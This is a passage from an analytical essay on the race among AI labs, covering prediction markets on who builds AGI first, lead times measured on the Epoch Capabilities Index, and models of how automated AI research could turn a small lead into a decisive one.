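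A trader also has to consider what a dollar will be worth after AGI. An extra dollar will matter less if everyone becomes rich, and she may never collect it if AGI leads to a catastrophe. If this risk is the same for every lab, it lowers all the prices without changing the ranking, but if it differs between labs, it can distort the ranking too. Suppose a trader gives two labs a 50% chance each of being first, but expects half of Lab B's victories, and none of Lab A's, to end in a collapse that wipes out all winnings. She would pay up to 50 cents for A and only 25 cents for B. Scaled to add up to 100%, her prices would make A a 67% favourite, even though she thinks the labs are equally likely to win. A lab could therefore look like an outsider because it is the most likely to seize overriding power.

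The small print can distort prices as well, as in the Manifold market that rewards the most progress if nobody has built human-level AGI by 2030. Imagine a trader who gives a 40% chance that someone builds it in time. In that case, she thinks, Google has a 25% chance of being first. If nobody builds it, she gives Google a 40% chance of having made the most progress. Google's contract is then worth

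0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 40% = 34%

to her, although she sees only a 10% chance that Google will build human-level AGI first and by the deadline. The other 24 points are a bet on who will be ahead in an unfinished race.

### What counts as an announcement

Announcement contracts avoid some of these problems by setting a near deadline and asking only what a company says. But a company might reach AGI and keep quiet, or announce it without having it. The chance of an announcement therefore has two parts:

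P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement, given no AGI)

A price of 12% could come from a trader who gives OpenAI a 20% chance of building AGI in time, expects it to announce a real success 60% of the time, and rules out a false claim. It could also come from a trader who thinks AGI has only a 2% chance of arriving by then but puts the chance of a false claim at about 11%. A lab can also claim to have built AGI after another lab has made the same claim, so a high price for one does not imply low prices for its rivals.

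Greg Brockman's "AGI era" remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra gave traders a test case. Tech Trenches (2026), a newsletter by a software engineer, cites the news site Axios as reporting that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when a reporter asked him about it, and noted that no contract depended on it any more.

Those remarks weaken the case for Yes on both exchanges because they describe AGI in terms that no test could check. There is no known record of either exchange ruling on the remarks, and Benzinga's 7 September headline suggests that betting was still open.

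The exchanges would settle a dispute in very different ways. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member at Kalshi decides whether events satisfy the rules. Polymarket leaves disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their coins on an answer. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so each voter has a reason to back whichever answer they expect the others to choose. That is usually the true answer, because strangers can agree on the truth most easily and because UMA would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes.

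The system works poorly when a contract's wording is vague. Polymarket's traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, which he had vowed not to do until the war ended. He appeared in a jacket, and it was unclear whether it counted as a suit. Most news organisations at first refused to call it one, but some later did, and the voters changed sides several times before settling on No. Polymarket's AGI contract could have the same problem. Its rules also count a consensus of credible reporting, so the result might depend on how many newspapers wrote that OpenAI had "declared" AGI.

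None of these procedures would examine Astra itself. Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, which is closer to the definition of AGI in the company's charter than the mathematics and puzzle scores OpenAI published. But no GDPval score, high or low, would have affected the contract, so a trader could be right about the technology and still lose the bet.

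The end of the AGI clause in OpenAI's revenue-sharing deal with Microsoft shows how much business incentives can affect an AGI announcement. The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. While the clause stood, OpenAI had a reason to claim success and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. Ending the clause in April 2026 took away OpenAI's incentive, but it also made the claim less risky, because an announcement could no longer start a dispute over billions of dollars. In June OpenAI confirmed that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which gave it a new reason to impress investors and perhaps gave its lawyers a new reason to insist on careful wording.

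Prices hardly moved after the terms changed. OpenAI stood at 15% on Kalshi in early April, according to Solflare, and at 11.5 to 13 cents in the Polymarket trades that Struct lists for June. Perhaps traders thought the effects cancelled out, or had never taken the clause seriously. Little money was changing hands, so it is also possible that nobody bothered to correct the price.

The 2025 version of the contract was busier, with about 1,000 traders and a volume of $358,000. At one point that year, traders gave OpenAI about a 27% chance of announcing AGI before 2026, but it made no such announcement. This doesn't show that traders were too optimistic about AGI, since about three in four predictions at 27% should fail. They may instead have overestimated OpenAI's willingness to claim it had achieved AGI.

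An insider who bets on an AGI announcement may also control the outcome, since the person who decides what the company will say could bet first and then choose the words. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading makes prices more accurate, even if it is unfair to other traders. That is reasonable for a finished model, whose release date an employee may already know. The Information reported in late 2025 that companies were scrambling to stop insider bets, in a week when nearly $10 million had gone into bets on OpenAI's latest model.

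### How traders profit from a ranking

Leaderboard contracts have enough money behind them to reward careful research, but much of that research has little to do with who will build AGI. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, describes how Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, profited from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. He noticed that others were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour the new model. He bet $4,500 on Google's Gemini to be the month's best AI, buying at around 40 cents and selling at 87 cents a few hours later. The article says he made $10,000, but at those prices he would have received about $9,800 from the sale, so his profit was probably nearer $5,300.

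McCoy could profit before the month ended, even if Gemini didn't win, as long as he read the ranking correctly before others did. From the start of 2025 he had traded $3.2 million on Kalshi and earned $170,000, or about five cents for each dollar traded. Other traders look for differences in the odds between Kalshi and Polymarket. If one exchange sells Yes for 55 cents while the other sells No for 40, a trader can buy both for 95 cents and collect $1 whichever way the contract settles. This works only if both exchanges apply the same rules, but they check the leaderboard at different times of day.

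Rishab Jain, a Harvard undergraduate who had won $3,500 since June, searched the source files of Google's apps for changes that might reveal a new Gemini model before its launch. The day before GPT-5 came out, Sam Altman posted a picture of the Death Star from *Star Wars*. A Google DeepMind researcher replied with a picture of it under attack, which Jain took as a sign of confidence at Google. After GPT-5's debut, Elon Musk's posts praising Grok raised its price more than 500% within hours, though Grok's abilities cannot have changed that much in that time, and the price then lost nearly all of that gain.

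These traders probably make leaderboard prices more accurate, at least near the deadline. The economist Robin Hanson told the newspaper that people with slightly better information make more money, and that casual bettors will find it harder to compete as the markets grow. But the most profitable information is about release dates, voting rules and other traders' habits. A model's ability to automate research could matter far more for AGI, yet it would not affect the contract if the lab kept the model internal and off the leaderboard.

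Arena's visitors can vote only on models that are on the site, so a lab could lead the public ranking while trailing in the capability of models it hasn't released to the public, or the reverse. Lance notes that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it also launched Mythos 5 with much tighter access.

### Why Anthropic led one contest and Alphabet the other

In mid-June 2026 traders gave Anthropic an 85% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, but forecasters on Metaculus gave Alphabet a 33.1% chance of developing AGI first and Anthropic 26.4%. This may be because the two groups were thinking about different dates. A lab can have the most popular model this month while another has the money, chips and data to overtake it by 2032.

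Another possible reason is that the Metaculus forecast was out of date. Its question opened in August 2025, when Google was starting a run of six monthly wins in Polymarket's leaderboard contracts, and forecasters who entered a number then may not have returned to change it. Anthropic's rise from 17.7% in November to 26.4% in June fits this explanation, since opinion was moving towards the lab that had begun to win. The two groups also had different incentives, because the traders could lose money by the end of June, while the forecasters might wait years to learn whether they were right.

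Forecasters may simply doubt that a lead on a public ranking lasts. A rough calculation shows how strong this doubt could be. In August, Lance reported a 66.2% chance on Kalshi that Anthropic would top the text leaderboard at the end of 2026. Suppose that forecasters also believed this, and that they would give Anthropic a 15% chance of reaching AGI first if it failed to finish the year on top. To arrive at an overall chance of 26.4%, they would have to give it x if it did finish on top, where

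0.662 × x + 0.338 × 15% = 26.4%

This gives an x of about 32%. Even if Anthropic had no chance of winning after finishing the year below first place, x would be at most 40%. On these figures, Anthropic would probably lose the race to AGI even if it topped the ranking.

The calculation combines two groups of people and prices taken two months apart, so it is only a plausibility check. It also doesn't settle the disagreement between the runaway and photo-finish forecasters. The photo-finish forecaster could say that leads are temporary and will remain so. The runaway forecaster could reply that they are temporary until one lab automates its research, and that this lab may not be today's leader.

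### Asking about the gap

The first-to-AGI shares are still useful to anyone whose plans depend on a particular lab. An investor who buys Alphabet stock because they expect Alphabet to build AGI first is betting on an outcome to which forecasters give a one-in-three chance. By the same odds, a regulator that watched only Alphabet, the favourite, would have a two-in-three chance of watching the wrong lab. The shares don't measure how far ahead the first lab will be, so plans that depend on the size of its lead need separate forecasts.

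Astral Codex Ten says that many of the most important forecasting questions are long-term, conditional or hard to resolve, such as whether selling American chips to China would help China win the AI race. It argues that these problems can be solved, but that exchanges have little incentive to look for solutions because sports make up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume. A question about a decisive lead has all three problems, though careful wording can reduce them.

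The most direct question would be "After one lab's model first passes an agreed test of AGI, how many months will pass before a model from a separately owned lab passes it?" Forecasters could divide 100% among less than three months, three to twelve months, one to three years, and longer or never. A forecaster who expects one lab to pull far ahead would put nearly everything on the last option, and one who expects a close finish would put nearly everything on the first, so their disagreement would become visible. An outside body should run the test, and the labs' own announcements should not count. The test should also cover models that the labs have not released, because otherwise a delay in release would look like a delay in capability.

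Conditional questions could supply the missing factor in the sum. One would be "If Alphabet is the first to develop AGI, will it earn more from AI in the fifth year afterwards than all other developers combined?", with equivalent questions for Anthropic, OpenAI and the other labs. If a different lab is first, the platform cancels the question and returns any stakes. Multiplying each answer by that lab's chance of being first and adding the results would give the chance that the first lab goes on to dominate, by this measure. These questions suit a site like Metaculus, where forecasters don't stake money, because a trader's money could be tied up for more than a decade.

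Forecasters could also practise on a question that resolves soon: "On 31 December 2027, will any lab hold a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that it reached at least twelve months earlier and that no rival has matched?" Their money would be at stake for little more than a year, and repeating the question annually would show whether they can predict leads. Repeated No answers would count against the claim that leads are already growing. They would be weaker evidence about AGI itself, since people who forecast a runaway lead expect the gap to open only once a lab's systems can do its research.

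## How far ahead the leading lab is, and for how long

Nobody can yet measure how far ahead the first lab to build AGI will be, but there are good records of the leads labs have held so far. On the most widely used index, the best public model has usually been a few weeks to a few months ahead of its nearest rival since early 2024. A lead can mean the gap in scores on a given day, or the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present score (the lead time). Lead time is more informative about a race, because a follower might take a month or a year to close the same five-point gap.

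### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can't track a lead for long, because its scores don't separate models when nearly all of them fail it or nearly all pass. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by drawing on more than 50 benchmarks of varying difficulty.

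The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates the difficulties from all the results at once, so a benchmark on which strong models do badly gets a high difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can therefore be compared, as long as results from other models link the tests they did take. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a capability score.

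Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ten points should mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When the index was new, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. At that rate, a model with a two-point lead could handle tasks about a third longer than its rival could (2^(2/5) ≈ 1.32).

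### Turning points into weeks

If the frontier moves at a steady pace, a gap in points converts into time:

lead time = score gap / yearly pace of the frontier

Epoch AI first estimated that the frontier had advanced by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. It later estimated the pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

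After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put it at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. At 15 points a year, OpenAI's lead was

2 / 15 ≈ 0.13 years, or about seven weeks

Using 14 points a year adds only a few days to the seven-week lead. Rounding matters more, since the true gap between rounded scores of 166 and 164 could be from one to three points, or three and a half to ten weeks. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June, ran from 159.3 to 165.8, or about eleven weeks either side of the central estimate. Some of this error probably affects rival models alike and cancels out when they are compared, but a seven-week lead is still hard to tell from a tie.

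The formula estimates how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level. It doesn't reliably predict when the follower will catch up, because labs advance in jumps. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, while Anthropic's best public model in Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 155.9. The formula gives a lead of about five months. Anthropic passed OpenAI 47 days later with Fable 5, which it had presumably been training for some time.

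### Who has led

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, longer than any other model. That July, Anthropic's Claude 2 was nearly seven points behind. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on 29 February 2024, the first of 17 models to hold first place between then and June 2026. Epoch AI calculates that these models led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days.

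In many of these changes, the new leading model came from the same company as the old one. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands" 17 times, but OpenAI often replaced its own model, as when GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 in October 2025. A recount from Epoch AI's September 2026 data shows that the leading model changed 17 times up to June 2026, but the leading company changed only nine times. The table adds a tenth change of company, OpenAI's return to first place with Astra.

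| Company in the lead | From | Model that took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 | 216 |
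| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86 |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – |

The frontier looks much less contested when counted this way. OpenAI led on 1,020 of the 1,183 days between GPT-4's release and 9 June 2026, or 86% of the time. No other company stayed in front for as long as three months. But OpenAI's lead was often small. On 5 February 2026, for example, it released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.0. That gap equals about a month of progress.

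Some of the changes of leader in the table may not be real. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but each score was uncertain by several points. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if its score is higher by any amount, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds new results and refits the index. Whether Anthropic took the lead in June 2026 depends on the version of the index. ProPakistani reported at the time that Fable 5 had taken first place by 161 to 160. In the data behind Epoch AI's count of 17 leaders, Fable 5 has 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3, so Anthropic didn't take the lead. By September, Epoch AI had Fable 5 ahead again, by 162.5 to 161.7.

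By 26 November the two companies were level at about 174, as Parekh noted. If both scores round to 174, the gap is under a point, a lead of less than four weeks. Both scores are above the 168.6 that Epoch AI's trend line gives for that date, but just inside its 90% prediction interval.

A rise from 166 to 174 in twelve weeks would be more than twice the usual pace, but some of it may come from a change in the index. Epoch AI's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's November scores is therefore safer than comparing November scores with September scores.

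### The labs further back

The companies outside the top two were further behind last summer. A simple way to measure their lag is to find when the frontier first reached a new model's score. On 13 August 2026 Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 157.1 on the index, Google's best result at that point. OpenAI had passed that level on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, so Google was a little over five months behind. xAI's Grok 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which also came out in August, were each about six months behind.

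The same method gives the lag of open-weight models. The table lists five from Chinese developers, calculated from Epoch AI's September data.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | ECI | First model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 7 months |
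| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 months |

Except for DeepSeek-R1's, these lags fit Heather West's estimate that Chinese models are four to eight months behind. They are at the low end of Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months at most. The lag can change quickly, as it did when Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and scored five points higher.

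The real lag is probably somewhat longer than the index implies. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The table also compares the frontier with whichever Chinese developer was doing well at the time, so an individual developer can be further behind. DeepSeek's best model in August scored 155.2, about two points below Kimi K3's July score.

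*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that China benefits from having AI ability spread across many companies. The American frontier is largely a contest between three companies, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan. Gul thinks there may never be one Chinese company that beats the top American labs on every measure, but different companies may overtake them in different skills. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, already has one of the most capable video generators. If he is right, comparing only the best American and best Chinese general models would miss much of the competition.

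### Different tests, different leaders

American labs lead in different skills too. Epoch AI calculates ECI scores for single domains on the same scale as the general index. Lee reported that OpenAI's Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but reached only 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 167. Anthropic was therefore three points ahead in software engineering, although OpenAI led by two points overall. If software engineering scores rise at the same pace as general ones, Anthropic's lead there was about ten weeks. Anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research might care more about that lead than about the general one.

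Other organisations weigh the skills differently and get different winners. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first on its Intelligence Index and Astra second, with Meta third among labs. In October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) put Anthropic first on that index and Google first on Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. Google then led the Intelligence Index too, until Fable 5.2 overtook it in mid-November, as PYMNTS reported. In August, Google had been about five months behind on the ECI. The ECI and the Intelligence Index aren't the same, but a lab that really needed five months to catch up would not normally be ahead three months later.

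Comparisons get harder as models approach the maximum score on a benchmark. Benaich notes that models now come close to the maximum within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. Near the maximum, small differences in scores imply large differences in capability, because the S-shaped curve relating the two never quite reaches 100%. A perfect score would therefore imply infinite capability. A statistician can avoid this by treating 100% as, say, 99% or 99.9%, but on the ECI's curve, choosing 99.9% places the model about 50% further above the benchmark's difficulty than choosing 99%. Tim H (2026) raises this problem for the new version of the index in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. It matters most for the leading models, because they have the largest number of perfect scores.

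Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on ECI scores greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. He relies on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and he thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them. His criticism does not change which lab is ahead, but it suggests that a two-point lead may help a lab's researchers less than a time horizon a third longer would imply.

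### Models the public cannot use

The largest gap in these records is that they mostly cover released models. Epoch AI's June data listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Google's unreleased AI co-mathematician, but had no ECI score for either. As on Arena, a lab that holds back its best model looks weaker than it is. If leader and follower keep up the same pace, the real lead is

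real lead = public lead + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Suppose two labs release equally capable models on the same day, but one had its model ready five months earlier and the other two months earlier. The first lab is three months ahead. Most measured leads are shorter than that, so differences in release policy could mean that the lab that appears to lead is behind.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of measure in November 2026, in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It tracks how well a model predicts the next token of text (usually a word or part of one) before any training in particular skills. The usual measure, called the loss or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A better model has a lower loss, and a model that always gave the right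 token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

According to Parekh, who read the values off OpenAI's chart, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. It barely moved from late 2023 to 2025, then dropped in 2026 from 0.87 for GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased model had already reached about 0.73.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much OpenAI is holding back. Its public models improved by 0.11 in about nine months, so an improvement of 0.03 would take

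0.03 / 0.11 × 9 ≈ 2.5 months

That is longer than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on most days since 2024, so the tie at 174 is weak evidence about which lab has the best model in-house. OpenAI isn't necessarily ahead, since Anthropic may have an unreleased model that is just as good or better.

According to thezvi, OpenAI called on other labs to publish their own figures and suggested using them to pace development. If every lab published figures that included unreleased models, outsiders could see how far each lab's private work was ahead of its products. They could also see whether one lab had begun to improve much faster than before, perhaps months before it released anything.

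However, the figures would not show which lab was ahead. Pachocki accepts that they can't be compared cleanly between companies, because each lab measures loss on its own data. A fair comparison would need a shared set of text that no lab had trained on, and it would have to score models per character because labs divide text into tokens differently. Even then, loss would miss the gains from letting a model reason before it answers, which have driven much of the ECI's rise since 2024. A lab with a large secret lead would also have the most to lose by reporting its best model, so a voluntary scheme might miss the kind of lead that matters most.

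### If progress speeds up

Faster progress could widen the capability gap between labs even if their order and the time between them stayed the same. If the frontier moved at 30 points a year instead of 15, a follower seven weeks behind would be four points behind instead of two. If points still converted to task length at the old rate, the leader's models could handle tasks about 74% longer than the follower's models could, up from 32%.

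The record since 2024 also comes from a period when several labs were improving at similar rates, and the formula for lead time relies on that. If the leader doubled its pace to 30 points a year while the follower stayed at 15, a two-point gap would grow to 17 points in a year, and the follower would then need nearly 14 months to reach the leader's score at that point.

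## Whether automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one

Automated research could widen a leading lab's lead by letting it progress faster than its followers. Suppose Lab A's system becomes good enough in March to do most of the lab's research. Better research produces a better system, which then does better research. Lab B's system reaches the same level in June, but by then Lab A has had three months of faster progress. This is the strongest argument for a single winner. If it is right, the leads of a few weeks or months since 2024 are a poor guide to future leads, because people did nearly all the research in those years.

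But B can automate its own research from June, and it then speeds up as A did. A may end up much further ahead in capability without being any further ahead in time.

### From one machine to a whole industry

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far surpassing people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. His argument compares machines with people and does not establish how soon a second such machine would follow the first.

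The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this question on their shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one project might find a few deep insights into how minds work and build a system that could improve its own design. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes slightly more than one other to split, so the output keeps growing on its own. He thought the system could then become overwhelmingly capable before anyone else had anything like it.

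Hanson thought it very unlikely that a single team could outgrow the rest of the world. In his view, a capable mind needs vast knowledge and many small improvements from many sources. Teams can buy or copy each other's improvements, so a team that kept to itself would lose the benefit of everyone else's work.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree largely about how much of a lab's progress comes from its own research. Doubling the speed of a lab's own research makes its overall progress only 2% faster if the lab makes 2% of the discoveries it uses, but 90% faster if it makes 90% of them. So far, several companies have reached similar capability within months of each other, as Hanson would have expected, but they used one general method for code, mathematics and language, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture.

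In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that even a "soft takeoff", with gradual progress across many projects, could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned that during the industrial era, a country with technology 30 years ahead of the others could probably have dominated them. If technology now advanced 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. Leads of that length are fairly common. He also thought a company could keep its ideas secret for a few years more easily than an industrialising country could for decades.

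Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a serious mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers 10 ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If research speeds up tenfold, the rival discovers 100 ideas a year and catches up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 300 secret ideas.

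He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. This assumes that each project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

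Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". The reader had a point, because when research moves fast, a lab that is only slightly ahead in time may be too far ahead in ideas for others to catch up.

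### When the loop speeds up

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought in Oxford, has tried to estimate how fast the loop could run. In an earlier model of his, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It becomes significantly superhuman within another year. In 2025, he and his Forethought colleagues examined whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software, without more chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

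Their model borrows an equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

- S is the level of the lab's AI software, or how much useful work the lab gets from a fixed set of chips.
- R is research effort.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
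- β (beta) measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the progress from a given effort by about 30%.
- k is a constant that covers everything else.

While people do the research, R depends on how many people the lab hires. Once AI does it all, better software also means more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to S. The equation becomes

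growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If they are equal, software doubles at regular intervals. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the AI systems keep improving.

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to software research. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. Estimates from past human research are about 1.4 for computer vision but only about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden took 1.2 as their central value for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought full automation had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

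A ratio just above 1 gives only mild acceleration. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2. If software then takes 12 months to double the first time, the next doubling takes 11.2 months. The doubling time falls to six months only after ten doublings, when the software is about 1,000 times better. A sudden explosion therefore also needs a large jump in speed when AI takes over the research, or much higher returns.

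Labs also need chips to run experiments. A thousand more AI researchers may have plenty of ideas, but they will have to wait in line to test them. Suppose that doubling the AI researchers while experimental computing power stays fixed raises research effort by a factor of only 2^a, where a is between 0 and 1. The equation is then

growth rate of S = k × S^(aλ − β)

With a ratio of 1.2, progress accelerates only if a is above 0.83 (1 ÷ 1.2), so even a moderate shortage of chips could stop the acceleration.

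The severity of the shortage of computing power would depend on whether labs can learn enough from small experiments. Better software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, so AI researchers could run more of them on the same chips. But if a lab has to test ideas on models nearly as large as its best one, its experiments will keep growing as its models do. Using data on four AI labs, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated that research labour can replace computing power well if small experiments are enough, but hardly at all if experiments have to be nearly full size. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, is among the sceptics in *RSI Is the New AGI* and points to bottlenecks in both data and computing power.

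### What a three-month lead is worth

If two labs follow the same path at different times, the leader's advantage in software is

advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Software doubles every | Leader's advantage with a one-month lag | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| Month | 2 times | 8 times |
| Week | About 20 times | About 8,000 times |

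In every row, the follower in the last column reaches any given level three months after the leader, whether the leader is then 1.2 times or 8,000 times ahead.

A lead is easy to exaggerate when automation speeds up research. Suppose Lab A automates its research in January and its software starts to double every month, while Lab B's still doubles every year. In April, B reaches the level A had in January, but A is now 8 times ahead. B would need three years to close that gap at its old pace, so an observer might say that A has a three-year lead. But if B's new system lets it automate its research in April and its software also starts to double every month, B will reach A's April level by July.

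A rival with about eight times as many chips could match the output of a leader whose software is eight times as efficient, but no rival could get enough chips to offset an 8,000-fold advantage. These multiples describe how efficiently software uses chips, so an 8,000-fold advantage doesn't mean that the leader's system is 8,000 times better at persuading people or designing drugs.

The gap in capability matters most when the two labs' systems meet directly. If A's system attacks B's network in June, B has to defend itself with what it has then, even if it will have an equally good system in September. The lag in time matters more for slow projects, such as building factories or winning customers, because B may catch up before A finishes.

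Training time also limits what A can do with a short lead. If each generation of models takes four months to train and test, A cannot complete another generation in three months. It may still gain from quicker changes, such as better tools around an existing model. A software explosion may also run into a limit on how efficient software can become. In that case A's software stops improving once it reaches the limit, and B's catches up three months later.

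The lag itself grows if A's loop runs faster than B's, perhaps because A has more chips. If B automates its research in April, when A is 8 times ahead, but doubles its software only every two months, A will be 64 times ahead by October. B will then need another 12 months to reach A's October level, so the lag will have grown from three months to a year. A's head start alone would not have lengthened the lag. A forecast of a runaway winner therefore needs a reason to expect that the leader will stay faster after its rivals automate too.

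### The single leader in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, made the runaway argument familiar to a wide audience. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's systems first speed up its algorithmic progress by 50%, then about fiftyfold by September 2027. The fiftyfold figure accounts for a shortage of chips, without which hundreds of thousands of AI researchers thinking at about 50 times human speed would achieve far more.

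At a fiftyfold pace, a three-month lag equals more than 12 years of progress at the old speed, so OpenBrain's lead looks overwhelming even though its nearest rivals are only months behind. *AI 2027* assumes a single leader, partly to avoid singling out a real company, so the scenario is weak evidence that there will be one. It is better evidence of what could follow if a company held a lead of several months when automated AI research became very fast.

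Since then the authors have mainly revised their dates. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was around 2030. In April 2026 the group moved its forecasts to earlier dates. *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and others, recommends ways to delay superintelligence. In its scenario, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other to avoid a race.

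In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are tied on the ECI, so no real lab has a lead like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027*. The speed of research is closer to the scenario. After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this was several months ahead of the scenario's timetable. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, now the common name for the loop.

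### How fast Anthropic's loop is running

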